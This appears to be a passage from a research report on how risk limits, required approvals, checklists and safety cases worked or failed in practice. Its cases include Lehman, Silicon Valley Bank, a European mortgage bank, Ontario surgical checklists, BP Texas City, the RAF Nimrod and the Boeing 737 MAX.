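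The review found no good evidence for assuming that deposits would stay longer. Rising rates usually encourage depositors to move their money sooner, and the bank's deposits had grown too quickly for it to know how its depositors would behave. The bank was also removing hedges that would have protected it against higher rates. The chief risk officer stopped doing the job in April 2022, and the bank had no replacement until around the end of the year. The vacancy may have made it easier to change the assumption, but the earlier breaches happened while the bank had a chief risk officer.

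On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Its interest-rate risk had exceeded its limits, but managers changed a modelling assumption instead of reducing the risk. The bank had also failed its own tests of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis, but few people expected a run to happen so fast.

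| Bank | What staff detected | What they missed | What managers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | Risk above firm-wide and single-deal limits | Most of the possible losses in a crisis | Raised one limit, stopped enforcing the other |
| JPMorgan | 330 breaches in four months | Some of the losses, which traders hid | Changed the VaR model |
| Credit Suisse | Exposure to Archegos far above its limits | How large the loss could be | Left the breaches open |
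| Silicon Valley Bank | Interest-rate risk above its limit | How fast depositors could leave | Changed an assumption and removed hedges |

In all four cases the limits gave some warning, and managers overrode it. This is not true of every large loss. At UBS, the risk reports left out the super-senior CDOs, so managers had little warning to override.

### What happens at banks that did not fail?

All four banks lost heavily, so we cannot infer from their cases how often managers at other banks leave breaches open. The best evidence on other banks comes from confidential data that large banks must give US regulators under the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit. *Risk-averse Dealers in a Risk-free Market* (Li, Petrasek and Tian, 2025) studied 18 desks that trade US government bonds at 10 large banks from 2015 to March 2023. The average desk had a VaR of $4.2 million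 and a limit of $12.2 million, so without new trades, volatility would have had to almost triple to push it over the limit.

VaR limits for trading desks rarely changed. On any given day, there was a 99.5 per cent chance that a desk's limit stayed the same and a 0.29 per cent chance that the bank raised it, which works out to about one increase every 16 months. By contrast, Lehman raised its firm-wide limit three times in little more than a year.

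Li and colleagues also found that desks reduced their positions as they used more of their limits. When a desk's limit use was in the highest quarter of its recent range, the change in its net securities holdings over the following week was about 6 percentage points lower than when its limit use was in the lowest quarter. Over two weeks, the difference was about 8 points. The pattern also appeared among desks at the same bank on the same day, so it was not just a result of some banks becoming more cautious than others.

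A desk might sell bonds because its traders expect prices to fall, not because of the limit. To deal with this, Li and colleagues looked at what happened when a bank changed the limits of its other desks, since those changes should not depend on its traders' views of government bonds. They again found that tighter limits led to smaller positions, and the estimated effect was larger. But a bank that is cutting limits everywhere may also be telling its bond traders to be careful, so this method does not fully isolate the effect of the limit.

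*Cross-Asset Limit Allocation of Trading Desks* (Bräuning, Du and Stein, 2026) covers many more kinds of trading, with data on 1,114 desks at 16 banks between 2016 and 2023. Limits stayed the same in 84 per cent of desk-months, and increases were about as common as cuts. The median desk used about a quarter of its limit, and desks used more than two-thirds of their limits in just over 5 per cent of months.

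These figures suggest that the four cases are unusual. Desks may stay far below their limits because traders fear the consequences of a breach, or because banks set limits so generous that most desks would never reach them. Li and colleagues mention that compliance staff at large banks described substantial fines for traders who exceed their limits, though this comes from casual conversations. The finding that desks sell as they get closer to their limits supports the first explanation, but it does not rule out the second for desks that use only a quarter of their limit.

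These results mostly describe how desks behave before a breach. They also don't show what share of breaches ended in a cut in risk, an exception or a higher limit. Banks have to keep records of breaches and limit increases and show them to supervisors on request, so supervisors could measure that share directly.

The desks in these studies also differ from the four cases in who was responsible for the excess. A trader on a government bond desk cannot raise the desk's limit. At Lehman, the executives who wanted the deals controlled the limits, and at Silicon Valley Bank managers could change the assumptions that determined whether there was a breach. The evidence from trading desks supports limits that managers impose on their staff, but it is much less relevant to limits that executives set for themselves.

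### Why it matters who can change the limit

Suppose a deal has a 98 per cent chance of earning a bank $30 million and a 2 per cent chance of losing $2 billion. On average the bank loses 0.02 × 2,000 − 0.98 × 30 = $10.6 million. But if the head of the business gets a bonus of 1 per cent of any profit and pays nothing towards a loss, that person gains an average of $294,000. A risk limit will not stop the deal if the same person can raise the limit. A risk officer whose pay does not depend on the deal lacks this incentive to allow it.

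Executives can exceed risk limits because of honest mistakes as well as bad incentives. Valukas found that Lehman's executives did so because they wrongly expected the deals to be profitable. A limit is most useful when the people running a business are confident and mistaken. If they can change it whenever they disagree with it, it only prevents deals they already think are too risky. The same concern applies to AI companies that can revise their own capability thresholds.

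Limits that depend on profits have a similar weakness. Lehman's formula allowed more risk when the bank expected more revenue, so its limit tended to rise in good years, when risks could be building up unseen. Bräuning and colleagues found that other banks also give profitable desks higher limits. After a typical large wave of desk closures by competitors in one market, the remaining banks earned more in that market and raised their limits there by around 15 per cent. However, they cut their limits in other markets by a similar percentage, so they were moving a limited amount of risk to where it earned most rather than raising the total, as Lehman did.

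Independence from the business is important, but a separate risk department is not enough if it defers to the business. In 2006 and 2007 Lehman's risk function reported to the head of a business line. Credit Suisse's credit risk department could refuse trades, but the bank's exposure to Archegos stayed above its limits for eight months.

### The case for exceptions

Banning exceptions and making desks sell as soon as they exceed a limit would be simpler, but it could force banks to sell when investors need them to buy. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors rushed to sell US government bonds for cash and needed banks to buy them. But prices had become much more volatile, which raised the banks' VaR even on bonds they already held. On 13 March, the desks studied by Li and colleagues were using between 15 and 108 per cent of their limits.

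The desks closest to their limits bought less from clients and sold more to the Federal Reserve, often at lower prices. Selling was sensible for each desk, but when many banks sell at once, they push prices down further, which raises volatility and brings more desks to their limits. A bank that sells a safe bond at a bad price just to comply with a limit set in calmer times may also lose money unnecessarily.

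Banks raised some limits that month and cut none. On a given day, a desk had about a 3 per cent chance of getting a higher limit, ten times the usual rate. The increases were too small to offset the rise in measured risk. *Internal Risk Limits of Dealers and Corporate Bond Market Making* (2022) found the same for corporate bonds. The higher limits gave desks some room to keep trading but left them under pressure to be careful.

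Strict limits do less harm when only one bank is close to its limit. *Dealer Risk Limits and Currency Returns* finds that when a bank's limits tighten for reasons specific to that bank, trading in foreign currencies becomes more expensive, but the effect fades as other banks step in. Exceptions are therefore easier to justify in a general panic than when a single business wants to do a deal that its competitors could do instead.

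Lehman's executives could have used the same argument about temporary market conditions to defend their own breaches. Volatility did cause some of the rise in the firm's measured risk in the summer of 2007. But Lehman had also chosen to buy Archstone, a large investment it could not easily sell, knowing that the deal would break the limit. An exception for a desk that can sell its bonds within days is much less dangerous than one for an investment that will take years to sell.

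US rules for trading desks already require banks to have written procedures for approving any trade above a limit, an analysis that justifies any increase in the limit, and an independent review of both the analysis and the approval. An expiry date on each approval would also help, because someone would then have to justify the excess again or reduce the position. At Credit Suisse, the breaches could continue from week to week without anyone making a new decision to accept the risk.

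## Required checks before individual decisions

Required checks apply to single decisions before anyone carries them out, unlike risk limits, which apply to totals. The best evidence on such checks comes from a European bank, where mortgage defaults fell by more than half when risk managers had to approve the riskier loans. Surgical checklists, which operating teams complete themselves, made much less difference when hospitals across a Canadian province adopted them.

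### How the bank approved mortgages

In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) studied a bank that required a risk manager's approval for some mortgages but not others. Berg's 2014 draft describes the method in detail and covers 76,372 applications from February 2008 to September 2011.

A loan officer entered the applicant's income, debts and other details into the bank's computer system. The system calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and a loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. The system rejected applicants rated 9 or worse. Loan officers could approve 89 per cent of the remaining applications themselves, and a risk manager made the final decision on the other 11 per cent.

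Until April 2009, only loans above 100 per cent of the home's value needed a risk manager's approval. In May 2009 the bank extended the rule to applicants rated 6 to 8 who wanted to borrow 90 to 100 per cent, and to those rated 8 who wanted 72 to 90 per cent.

The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They read the same documents as the loan officer and asked questions by email or telephone. In one case, a risk manager refused a loan to a 45-year-old couple who had no savings and two expensive car loans, and who had not budgeted for repairs to the old house they wanted. In another, the risk manager approved a loan to a 30-year-old couple with no savings and only fixed-term jobs, after asking for their CVs and seeing that they had excellent degrees.

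The bank rewarded loan officers for the volume of their lending but paid risk managers a fixed salary. If too many loans defaulted, it blamed risk management. Risk managers therefore had reason to refuse doubtful loans, but they had also informally committed to accepting a certain share of applications, and they accepted about 80 per cent.

### How far defaults fell

Berg counted a loan as a default if, within two years, the borrower fell 90 days behind or the bank judged repayment unlikely. In the first period, loans between 90 and 100 per cent of the home's value did not need approval, and borrowers with ratings of 3 or 4 defaulted on 5.26 per cent of them. Above 100 per cent, where approval was compulsory, borrowers with the same ratings defaulted on 1.77 per cent. The default rate was about two-thirds lower among the larger loans, although one would expect it to be higher without the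 check.

This comparison is striking but not very reliable. The bank made only 437 loans above 100 per cent in that period, across all ratings, and about 13 of them defaulted. Berg also warns that people who ask to borrow more than the value of their home probably differ from those who stop at 100 per cent. A loan officer can move an application across that line by slightly changing the amount.

The change in May 2009 allows a better test. The table shows default rates for loans between 90 and 100 per cent of the home's value.

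| Borrower's rating | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 | Later rate as a share of earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (never needed approval) | 9.36% | 4.36% | 47% |
| 6 (needed approval from May 2009) | 14.15% | 2.54% | 18% |

Defaults fell in both groups, partly because the economy improved. If the rate for rating 6 had fallen in the same proportion as the rate for rating 5, it would have been about 6.6 per cent. It was 2.54 per cent, 61 per cent lower. Berg's difference-in-differences analysis, which uses all the affected and unaffected groups, finds a similar fall of about 60 per cent in the odds of default. Default rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the change, and the extra fall came around May 2009 rather than gradually.

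Berg also used regression discontinuity to compare ratings 5 and 6 after May 2009. Bank staff said that this cut-off determined who needed approval but did not affect the interest rate or anything else. Approval reduced the default rate by an estimated 3.3 percentage points. The main version of this test used only two rating grades on each side of the cut-off, which is few for estimating a trend, but the result was similar with more grades.

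These results are much stronger causal evidence than the studies of chief risk officers (CROs). They compare loans within one bank, so a generally cautious culture cannot explain the difference. The bank also changed who made the decision, whereas the law that made some US banks appoint a CRO had no measurable benefit.

### Can rejecting one application in five explain the fall?

Suppose that 1,000 people with ratings of 3 or 4 apply for loans above 100 per cent of the home's value, and that without a check 5.26 per cent of them would default. That is about 53 defaults. Risk managers reject 200 applications and accept 800, of which 1.77 per cent, or about 14, default. The other 38 or so defaults must have been among the 200 rejected applications:

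(5.26 − 0.8 × 1.77) ÷ 0.2 = 19.2 per cent

So the fall is arithmetically possible, but it would have been difficult to achieve. Risk managers, who never met the applicants, would have had to find almost three-quarters of the future defaulters by rejecting a fifth of the applicants. The rejected group would also have been riskier than any group to which the bank lent, since the highest default rate for any combination of rating and loan-to-value range was 17.4 per cent.

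The check may also have led loan officers to gather better evidence or discourage weak applicants, because they knew a risk manager would read the file. In conference slides, Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against making someone a saint. The Church rarely rejected candidates, but the official's presence encouraged others to prepare a proper case.

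Some indirect evidence supports this. Of the applications that needed approval, 28 per cent became loans, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The share is about a third lower, a bigger drop than the rejections alone would produce. If the missing third included the people who would have defaulted, the default rate within that third would need to be only about 12 per cent. But applicants who needed approval were also less likely to be existing customers, so more of them may have borrowed elsewhere.

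Rejecting applicants prevents some defaults, but it can also reduce profits because the bank loses interest from those who would have repaid. Berg estimates that 15 per cent of the rejected applicants would have defaulted within two years, or about 7.5 per cent a year. The bank expected to recover an average of 69 per cent of its money on such loans after a default, so it would have lost about 2.3 per cent of the amount lent each year. Its usual margin was about 1 per cent, so refusing these loans probably made sense.

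In *Session on “Risk Management”*, conference comments on the paper, DeYoung (2014) points out that the bank extended the rule during a downturn, when defaults were high. In a boom, the same rule might cost more than it saves. DeYoung also notes that the study does not show what happened to the bank's earnings or growth.

### Loan officers who changed the inputs

A loan officer could try to avoid the check by changing the application, for example by raising an applicant's stated income until a rating of 6 becomes a 5. If officers do this mainly for weak applicants, the default rate at rating 5 rises and the check looks more effective than it is.

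Berg had records of the officers' first entries as well as the final versions, so he could group applications by whether they would originally have needed approval and use that as an instrumental variable. The estimated effect fell from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, so manipulation explained only a small part of the result. But the new estimate was less precise and significant only at the 10 per cent level. The method would also fail to detect manipulation by an officer who knew the rule well enough to enter a false figure the first time.

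Manipulation was a bigger problem at a European bank that relied entirely on a computer's decision. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied almost a quarter of a million personal loan applications there in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*. If an applicant's rating was too low, the system refused the loan and the loan officer could not override it, but the officer could change the inputs and try again. Officers earned a bonus for each successful application.

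The 2013 version, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, gives an example from May 2009. A loan officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000, and the system rejected it. The officer reduced the debts to €10,000 and added €50 to the customer's monthly income, and the application passed. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, was rejected again, went back to €10,000 and made the loan.

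Officers most often made repeated attempts when a loan scored just below the pass mark. When the bank raised the pass mark in January 2009, the extra attempts moved with it. Some may have been honest corrections, which should not lead to more defaults. But at the old pass mark, 12.15 per cent of loans that took more than two attempts defaulted within a year, against 7.09 per cent of loans with the same final rating that took one or two. Berg and colleagues estimate that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

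Random checks of the paperwork after a loan was made did not prevent this. A human reviewer may be harder to fool than a computer, because a loan officer cannot keep trying different numbers until one works. At the mortgage bank, each officer always dealt with the same risk manager, who could learn whether to trust that officer. But neither study directly compares human and automatic checks.

### What happens when the pay changes

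Berg argues that the mortgage check worked because two people with the same information had opposite incentives. The effect was no larger for inexperienced loan officers, which is some evidence that the check did not work simply because risk managers had more experience. But the bank did not vary anyone's pay, so a second opinion might have helped even if both people had received a fixed salary.

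A pay experiment at a large US bank gives more direct evidence on incentives. In 2005 the bank cut the salaries of about half its small-business loan officers in New England by 20 per cent and offered them bonuses based mainly on how much they lent. The others kept their fixed salaries. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, compared the two groups before and after the change. The bank assigned officers to the groups according to which of two old personnel systems held their records. The assignment was not random, but the groups' applications and loans had been similar the year before.

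The bonuses were meant to encourage officers to find new customers. The number of applications did not increase, but officers on the new scheme made 31 per cent more loans, and the average loan was 15 per cent larger. They approved more than the customer had asked for in 17 per cent of cases, compared with about 3.5 per cent in the other group. The default rate rose by 1.2 percentage points from 4.3 per cent.

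The borrowers' credit scores were no worse than before. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers ignored warning signs that did not appear in the scores, such as doubts raised in an interview. The bank had a committee of the branch manager and the loan officers approve each loan, and officers lost their bonus if reviewers later found fault with more than 5 per cent of their approvals. But the officer receiving the bonus sat on the committee, and reviewers might not notice a concern that the officer had left out of the file.

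The bank's risk managers monitored defaults every month and recommended in early 2006 that the bank abandon the bonus scheme, which it did. They could act within about a year because bad loans showed up quickly.

Banks could try to remove the conflict by paying loan officers differently, instead of adding a second person to check their work. But DeYoung argues that volume bonuses may still be efficient if selling loans and spotting bad ones are different skills. A bank can then pay one group to sell and another to "weed out the mistakes", but this works only if the second group has the power to refuse loans.

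### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist aims to improve communication and make care more consistent. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals in eight cities around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. The study compared patients before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist, and had no control group.

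Ontario hospitals adopted surgical checklists between 2008 and 2010, when the provincial government began requiring them to publish how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after adoption. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

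Many of these were day operations, which are less dangerous. Among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, a much smaller drop than the near-halving in the first study. But the Ontario results do not rule out a worthwhile benefit. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase, and even a 10 per cent reduction would save many lives.

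One explanation is that staff did not really use the checklist. Ontario hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported, often by a nurse in the operating room. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations after it became compulsory. Lucian Leape, who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, doubted the reported figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. If his doubts are justified, this is a clear case of decoupling.

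At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by 77 per cent among patients whose checklist was complete, but did not fall among the others. Urbach and colleagues think much of this difference comes from selection rather than from completing the checklist. For example, a team rushing to save a dying patient may skip the checklist, and the patient may then die for reasons unrelated to it.

The first study may also have overestimated the benefit, because staff who know that researchers are watching tend to be more careful. Some other studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training. Ontario did not require such training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals had some kind of special programme or education. Enthusiasm does not seem to explain the difference, since hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than late adopters.

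Results elsewhere are also mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found no consistent benefit. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports more positive results from a Scottish study of several million hospital admissions. The study linked the checklist to a 37 per cent relative fall in deaths among surgical patients, with no similar improvement among other patients. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may explain some of the fall.

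The bank could not make a mortgage loan until someone outside the branch, with no bonus at stake, had agreed to it. A surgical team can tick every box on its checklist without changing how it works. This difference may explain why the mortgage check had a large effect and the surgical checklist did not, but mortgages and operations differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Why rare failures are harder to prevent

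The mortgages in Berg's study produced about 900 defaults within two years. That is enough for risk managers to learn what a bad loan looks like, and for a bank to find out whether its risk managers are good at their jobs. Someone who approves decisions that each have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster may never see one, and so gets almost no feedback.

Rare failures also make a check's benefit harder to see than the opportunities it blocks. In the example of 1,000 mortgage applicants, risk managers prevented one default for every five applications they rejected. If reviewers were just as good at spotting the one disaster expected in 10,000 decisions, they would reject 2,000 proposals and have about a 73 per cent chance of stopping it, or roughly 2,700 rejections for each disaster prevented. This could still be worthwhile if the disaster were bad enough, but managers would see thousands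 of lost opportunities and hardly ever a disaster avoided, so they might press reviewers to approve more.

Past data may also be a poor guide, because decisions that could cause a serious failure are often unlike earlier ones. In the US pay experiment, a statistical model based on earlier loans predicted defaults fairly well for normal-sized loans, but not for the unusually large ones that officers made under the bonus scheme.

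Checking decisions one at a time can also miss risks that build up across many of them, as it did at UBS. A mortgage reviewer might approve thousands of sensible loans that all default at the same time if house prices collapse. Berg measured the average default rate but not the bank's losses in a crisis.

Finally, the mortgage reviewers refused loans that averaged about €139,000, and the branch staff who proposed the loans had no power to overrule them. As with the limits on trading desks, Berg's results are good evidence for giving reviewers a veto over routine decisions, but they do not show that reviewers could still use it when a chief executive wants the deal.

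## Safety documents and practice in industrial disasters

An organisation can have a full set of safety documents and still be dangerous. At BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, staff signed off safety requirements they had not met. The engineers who wrote the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft assumed it was safe, and missed the hazard that destroyed one in 2006. Boeing used its hazard assessments to design the 737 MAX, but they relied on a false assumption about pilots. Safety cases may still be worth writing. Britain has required them on offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, and safety there has improved, though it is hard to tell how much the documents contributed.

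### Why paperwork and practice drift apart

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the standard account of decoupling. It distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and procedures) from its daily work. Organisations adopt many policies because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as signs of good management. For example, a company without a safety department looks negligent, regardless of what such a department would achieve.

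General rules often fit particular jobs badly, and enforcing them strictly would disrupt the work or document the mismatch. Managers therefore delegate to professionals, set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. For example, a hospital may count the patients it treats instead of those it cures. Managers and outside regulators assume everyone is acting in good faith, which Meyer and Rowan call the "logic of confidence".

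Meyer and Rowan expect more decoupling where results are hard to judge. A refinery can easily measure its petrol output, but not its protection against an explosion that might happen once in 30 years. They take no position on whether decoupling makes organisations less effective, and they suggest that good faith may encourage people to do their best. Their paper presents a theory with illustrations, so it cannot show how common decoupling is.

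Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, puts more weight on fear of blame. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are wrong. The secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation when this comes out. A detailed record of procedures reduces the secondary risk even if it does nothing about the primary one. Power thinks people who protect themselves this way act rationally, but that together they neglect the primary risk and stop giving honest opinions. Universities, for instance, now write such cautious references for students that employers learn little from them. Power offers examples rather than measurements, and describes his own review of 20 years of accountancy magazines as "impressionistic".

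Rae and Provan (2019) make a related distinction in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. "Safety work" is activity whose main purpose is managing safety, such as audits and risk assessments. The "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. Because prevention is very hard to demonstrate, organisations present evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mainly a performance, though they accept that it may also prevent injuries. Even when it doesn't, it can be necessary, because a company that cannot convince others it is doing enough for safety may have to stop operating.

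Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed safety professionals at work and found that they concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety to others and working relationships, and often could not state the objective of a task. The safety professionals found it hard to change physical conditions, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice. This fits the theory, but an ethnography cannot show whether the same companies would have had more accidents without their safety staff.

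### A plan for an oil spill

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle. He calls them "fantasy documents" because organisations use them to persuade people that experts are in control. One plan, for the US Postal Service, covered delivering mail after a nuclear war.

Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* examines the spill that began when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Alyeska, the oil companies' joint pipeline business, was responsible for the immediate response. Its plan was 248 pages long, and about two-thirds of it was maps and equipment lists. State regulators had insisted on a scenario for a large spill, so Alyeska added two pages of detail and a statement that such a spill was "highly unlikely".

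| | Alyeska's large-spill scenario | The Exxon Valdez spill |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | 200,000 barrels | About 260,000 barrels |
| Floating barriers | At the site within five hours | Around the ship after about 35 hours |
| Weather | Light wind, good visibility | Calm for two days, then 70 mph winds |
| Coordination | All agencies cooperate without confusion | Officials waited for others to decide |

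Alyeska had based the scenario on nearly ideal conditions, and the first two days were calm, but the response still started slowly. Workers had unloaded the barge that should have carried the barriers, and it was waiting for a replacement. The response also needed nearly 500,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, but only 4,000 gallons were available. A practice run, or comparing the stock with the amount the scenario required, would have exposed the shortage.

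Clarke doubts that any number of barriers could have contained so much oil, and does not blame Alyeska alone, since the state had approved the plan. Guillén (2001), reviewing *Mission Improbable*, points out that Clarke wavers between saying that such plans have no effect and that they increase the danger by making people less vigilant. Guillén suspects the latter. The Coast Guard had reduced its ability to monitor ships near Valdez before the accident, possibly from false confidence, but there is no proof that the plan was the reason. Clarke also describes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm.

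### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at Texas City restarted a processing unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The tower overfilled, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) published its final report in March 2007.

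BP had rules that should have prevented much of this. The startup procedure required operators to send liquid from the tower to storage, but an operator closed the valve. BP's safety guidelines called for supervisors and technically trained staff during a startup, but too few were present. Managers also did not effectively apply their policy of clearing nonessential people from the area. The 15 people who died were contractors working in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the equipment that released the liquid. The CSB describes a "check the box" mentality at the refinery, where staff completed the paperwork for requirements they had not met.

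This is a clear case of decoupling, but the operators had reasons for not following the procedures. The procedures were out of date and did not cover problems that kept occurring during startups, so operators had come to believe they could change the procedures. The control system also gave them a false reading, showing 7.9 feet of liquid sixteen minutes before the explosion when the actual depth was 158 feet. Staff had already reported faults in the level indicator, but the startup went ahead. The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

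BP mistook Texas City's very low rate of personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls, for a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. An invented example shows how the injury rate can stay low while the risk of an explosion grows. A refinery has 2,000 workers and 20 injuries a year, or 1 per 100 workers. It also has an explosion that kills 15 people once every 30 years on average, or half a death a year. If the risk of an explosion doubled, the combined rate of deaths and injuries would rise by only 0.025 per 100 workers in the long run. Preventing one sprained ankle every two years would cancel this out. In years without an explosion, the rate would not reflect the greater danger.

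At the CSB's urging, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. It examined all five of BP's US refineries but did not investigate the causes of the accident. The panel found that BP's safety audits concentrated on whether the legally required management systems existed, and that BP did not appear to use the audits to check whether those systems worked. Repeated audits found the same problems, especially overdue equipment inspections. As reports moved up the company, staff combined the figures from different refineries, so senior managers could no longer see how each refinery was doing.

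BP also did too little about accurate warnings it already had. Surveys, studies and audits had identified serious problems at Texas City, and the CSB describes managers' responses as typically "too little, too late". One of the key risks listed for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone". The CSB partly blames cost-cutting, including targets to cut budgets by 25 per cent in 1999 and again in 2005. The Baker panel found that BP had not always provided enough resources for safety, but could not determine whether the company had deliberately withheld them to save money.

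Before the explosion, BP could have found the gap between procedure and practice in the refinery's own records, including the five years of electronic startup records that the CSB later examined. Most startups of the unit had produced high liquid levels in the tower, and its vent stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated these events.

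The panel's findings also show that safety culture can only partly explain an accident. The panel found serious deviations from safe practice, and apparent complacency about major risks, at all five refineries. These weaknesses may have made an explosion more likely at every refinery, but they do not explain why it happened at Texas City rather than at one of the others. Poor equipment and the position of the trailers are more specific explanations.

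According to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025), organisations had satisfactorily completed 25 of the CSB's 26 recommendations from the Texas City accident by 2025. This is some evidence of change, but it does not show that explosions became less frequent. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that reports on lessons learned are often fantasy documents themselves, produced to prove that someone in authority has done something. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects Texas City to a later fatal fire at the Toledo refinery, one of the five refineries that the Baker panel had examined.

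### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. The fuel system and the duct had been dangerously close together for decades, and later modifications, including equipment for air-to-air refuelling, had increased the risk.

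The Ministry of Defence should have found this hazard through the Nimrod safety case it commissioned, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry's project team produced between 2001 and 2005. BAE's engineers were supposed to inspect the aircraft zone by zone, list the hazards and show how to control each one. They listed a fire risk in the compartment where the fire probably started, but did not recognise how dangerous the duct was. They also treated fuel leaks as improbable, although leaks were a familiar problem in the ageing fleet.

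Haddon-Cave calls the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE presented its work as complete in 2004, although it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. It did not tell the ministry how many hazards were open or unclassified. The ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the safety case without reading the reports properly or checking the work.

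Each organisation could point to another as a safeguard. BAE had a customer to accept its work, the customer had an independent adviser, and the adviser could rely on BAE's knowledge of the aircraft. This closely resembles the logic of confidence. The safety case also gave managers evidence that they had done what the rules required, as Power's theory would predict.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance when none is justified. Approval of a safety case is reassuring only if the reviewer would probably have refused a bad one. Suppose that one safety case in ten misses a fatal hazard, and that reviewers approve 99 per cent of the sound ones and 95 per cent of the flawed ones. An approved safety case then has a 9.6 per cent chance of being flawed, barely lower than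 the 10 per cent chance before review. If reviewers approved only 30 per cent of the flawed ones, the chance would fall to 3.3 per cent.

Someone could have found the gap by looking into the compartment and asking what would happen if fuel leaked onto the duct. Another Nimrod's hot-air duct ruptured in November 2004, which was also a warning. A safety case kept up to date would have had to address it.

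### The Boeing 737 MAX

One Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The main congressional account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

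Boeing had assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed pilots would recognise the problem and start correcting it within about four seconds, and it rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Partly because of that rating, Boeing considered it acceptable for the software to rely on a single sensor.

Unlike staff at Texas City, who ignored written requirements, Boeing's engineers used the hazard assessment to make design decisions, so a mistake in the assessment carried over into the aircraft. Boeing also gave MCAS more power over the aircraft late in development, and left it out of the pilots' manual. Pilots were supposed to react quickly to a system most of them had never heard of.

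Boeing had evidence that the assumption might be wrong. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". House investigators found that Boeing did not share this with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The slow response was a good reason for more tests, although one case does not show how an average pilot would react. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, noted in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Testing ordinary airline pilots with a failed sensor and all the resulting alarms would have been a much better check.

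The FAA relied heavily on Boeing to check its own work. Under a system of delegated certification, Boeing employees approved parts of the design as the FAA's authorised representatives. They knew the aircraft better than most government engineers could, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure. Several representatives knew about the 10-second test and did not tell the FAA.

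A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary did not blame delegation. It concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that the certification system was effective. But the 737 MAX was still unsafe, and Peter DeFazio, the Democrat who chaired the House transportation committee, called it "compliant and not safe".

After the first crash, the FAA's own analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash happened about three months after that analysis.

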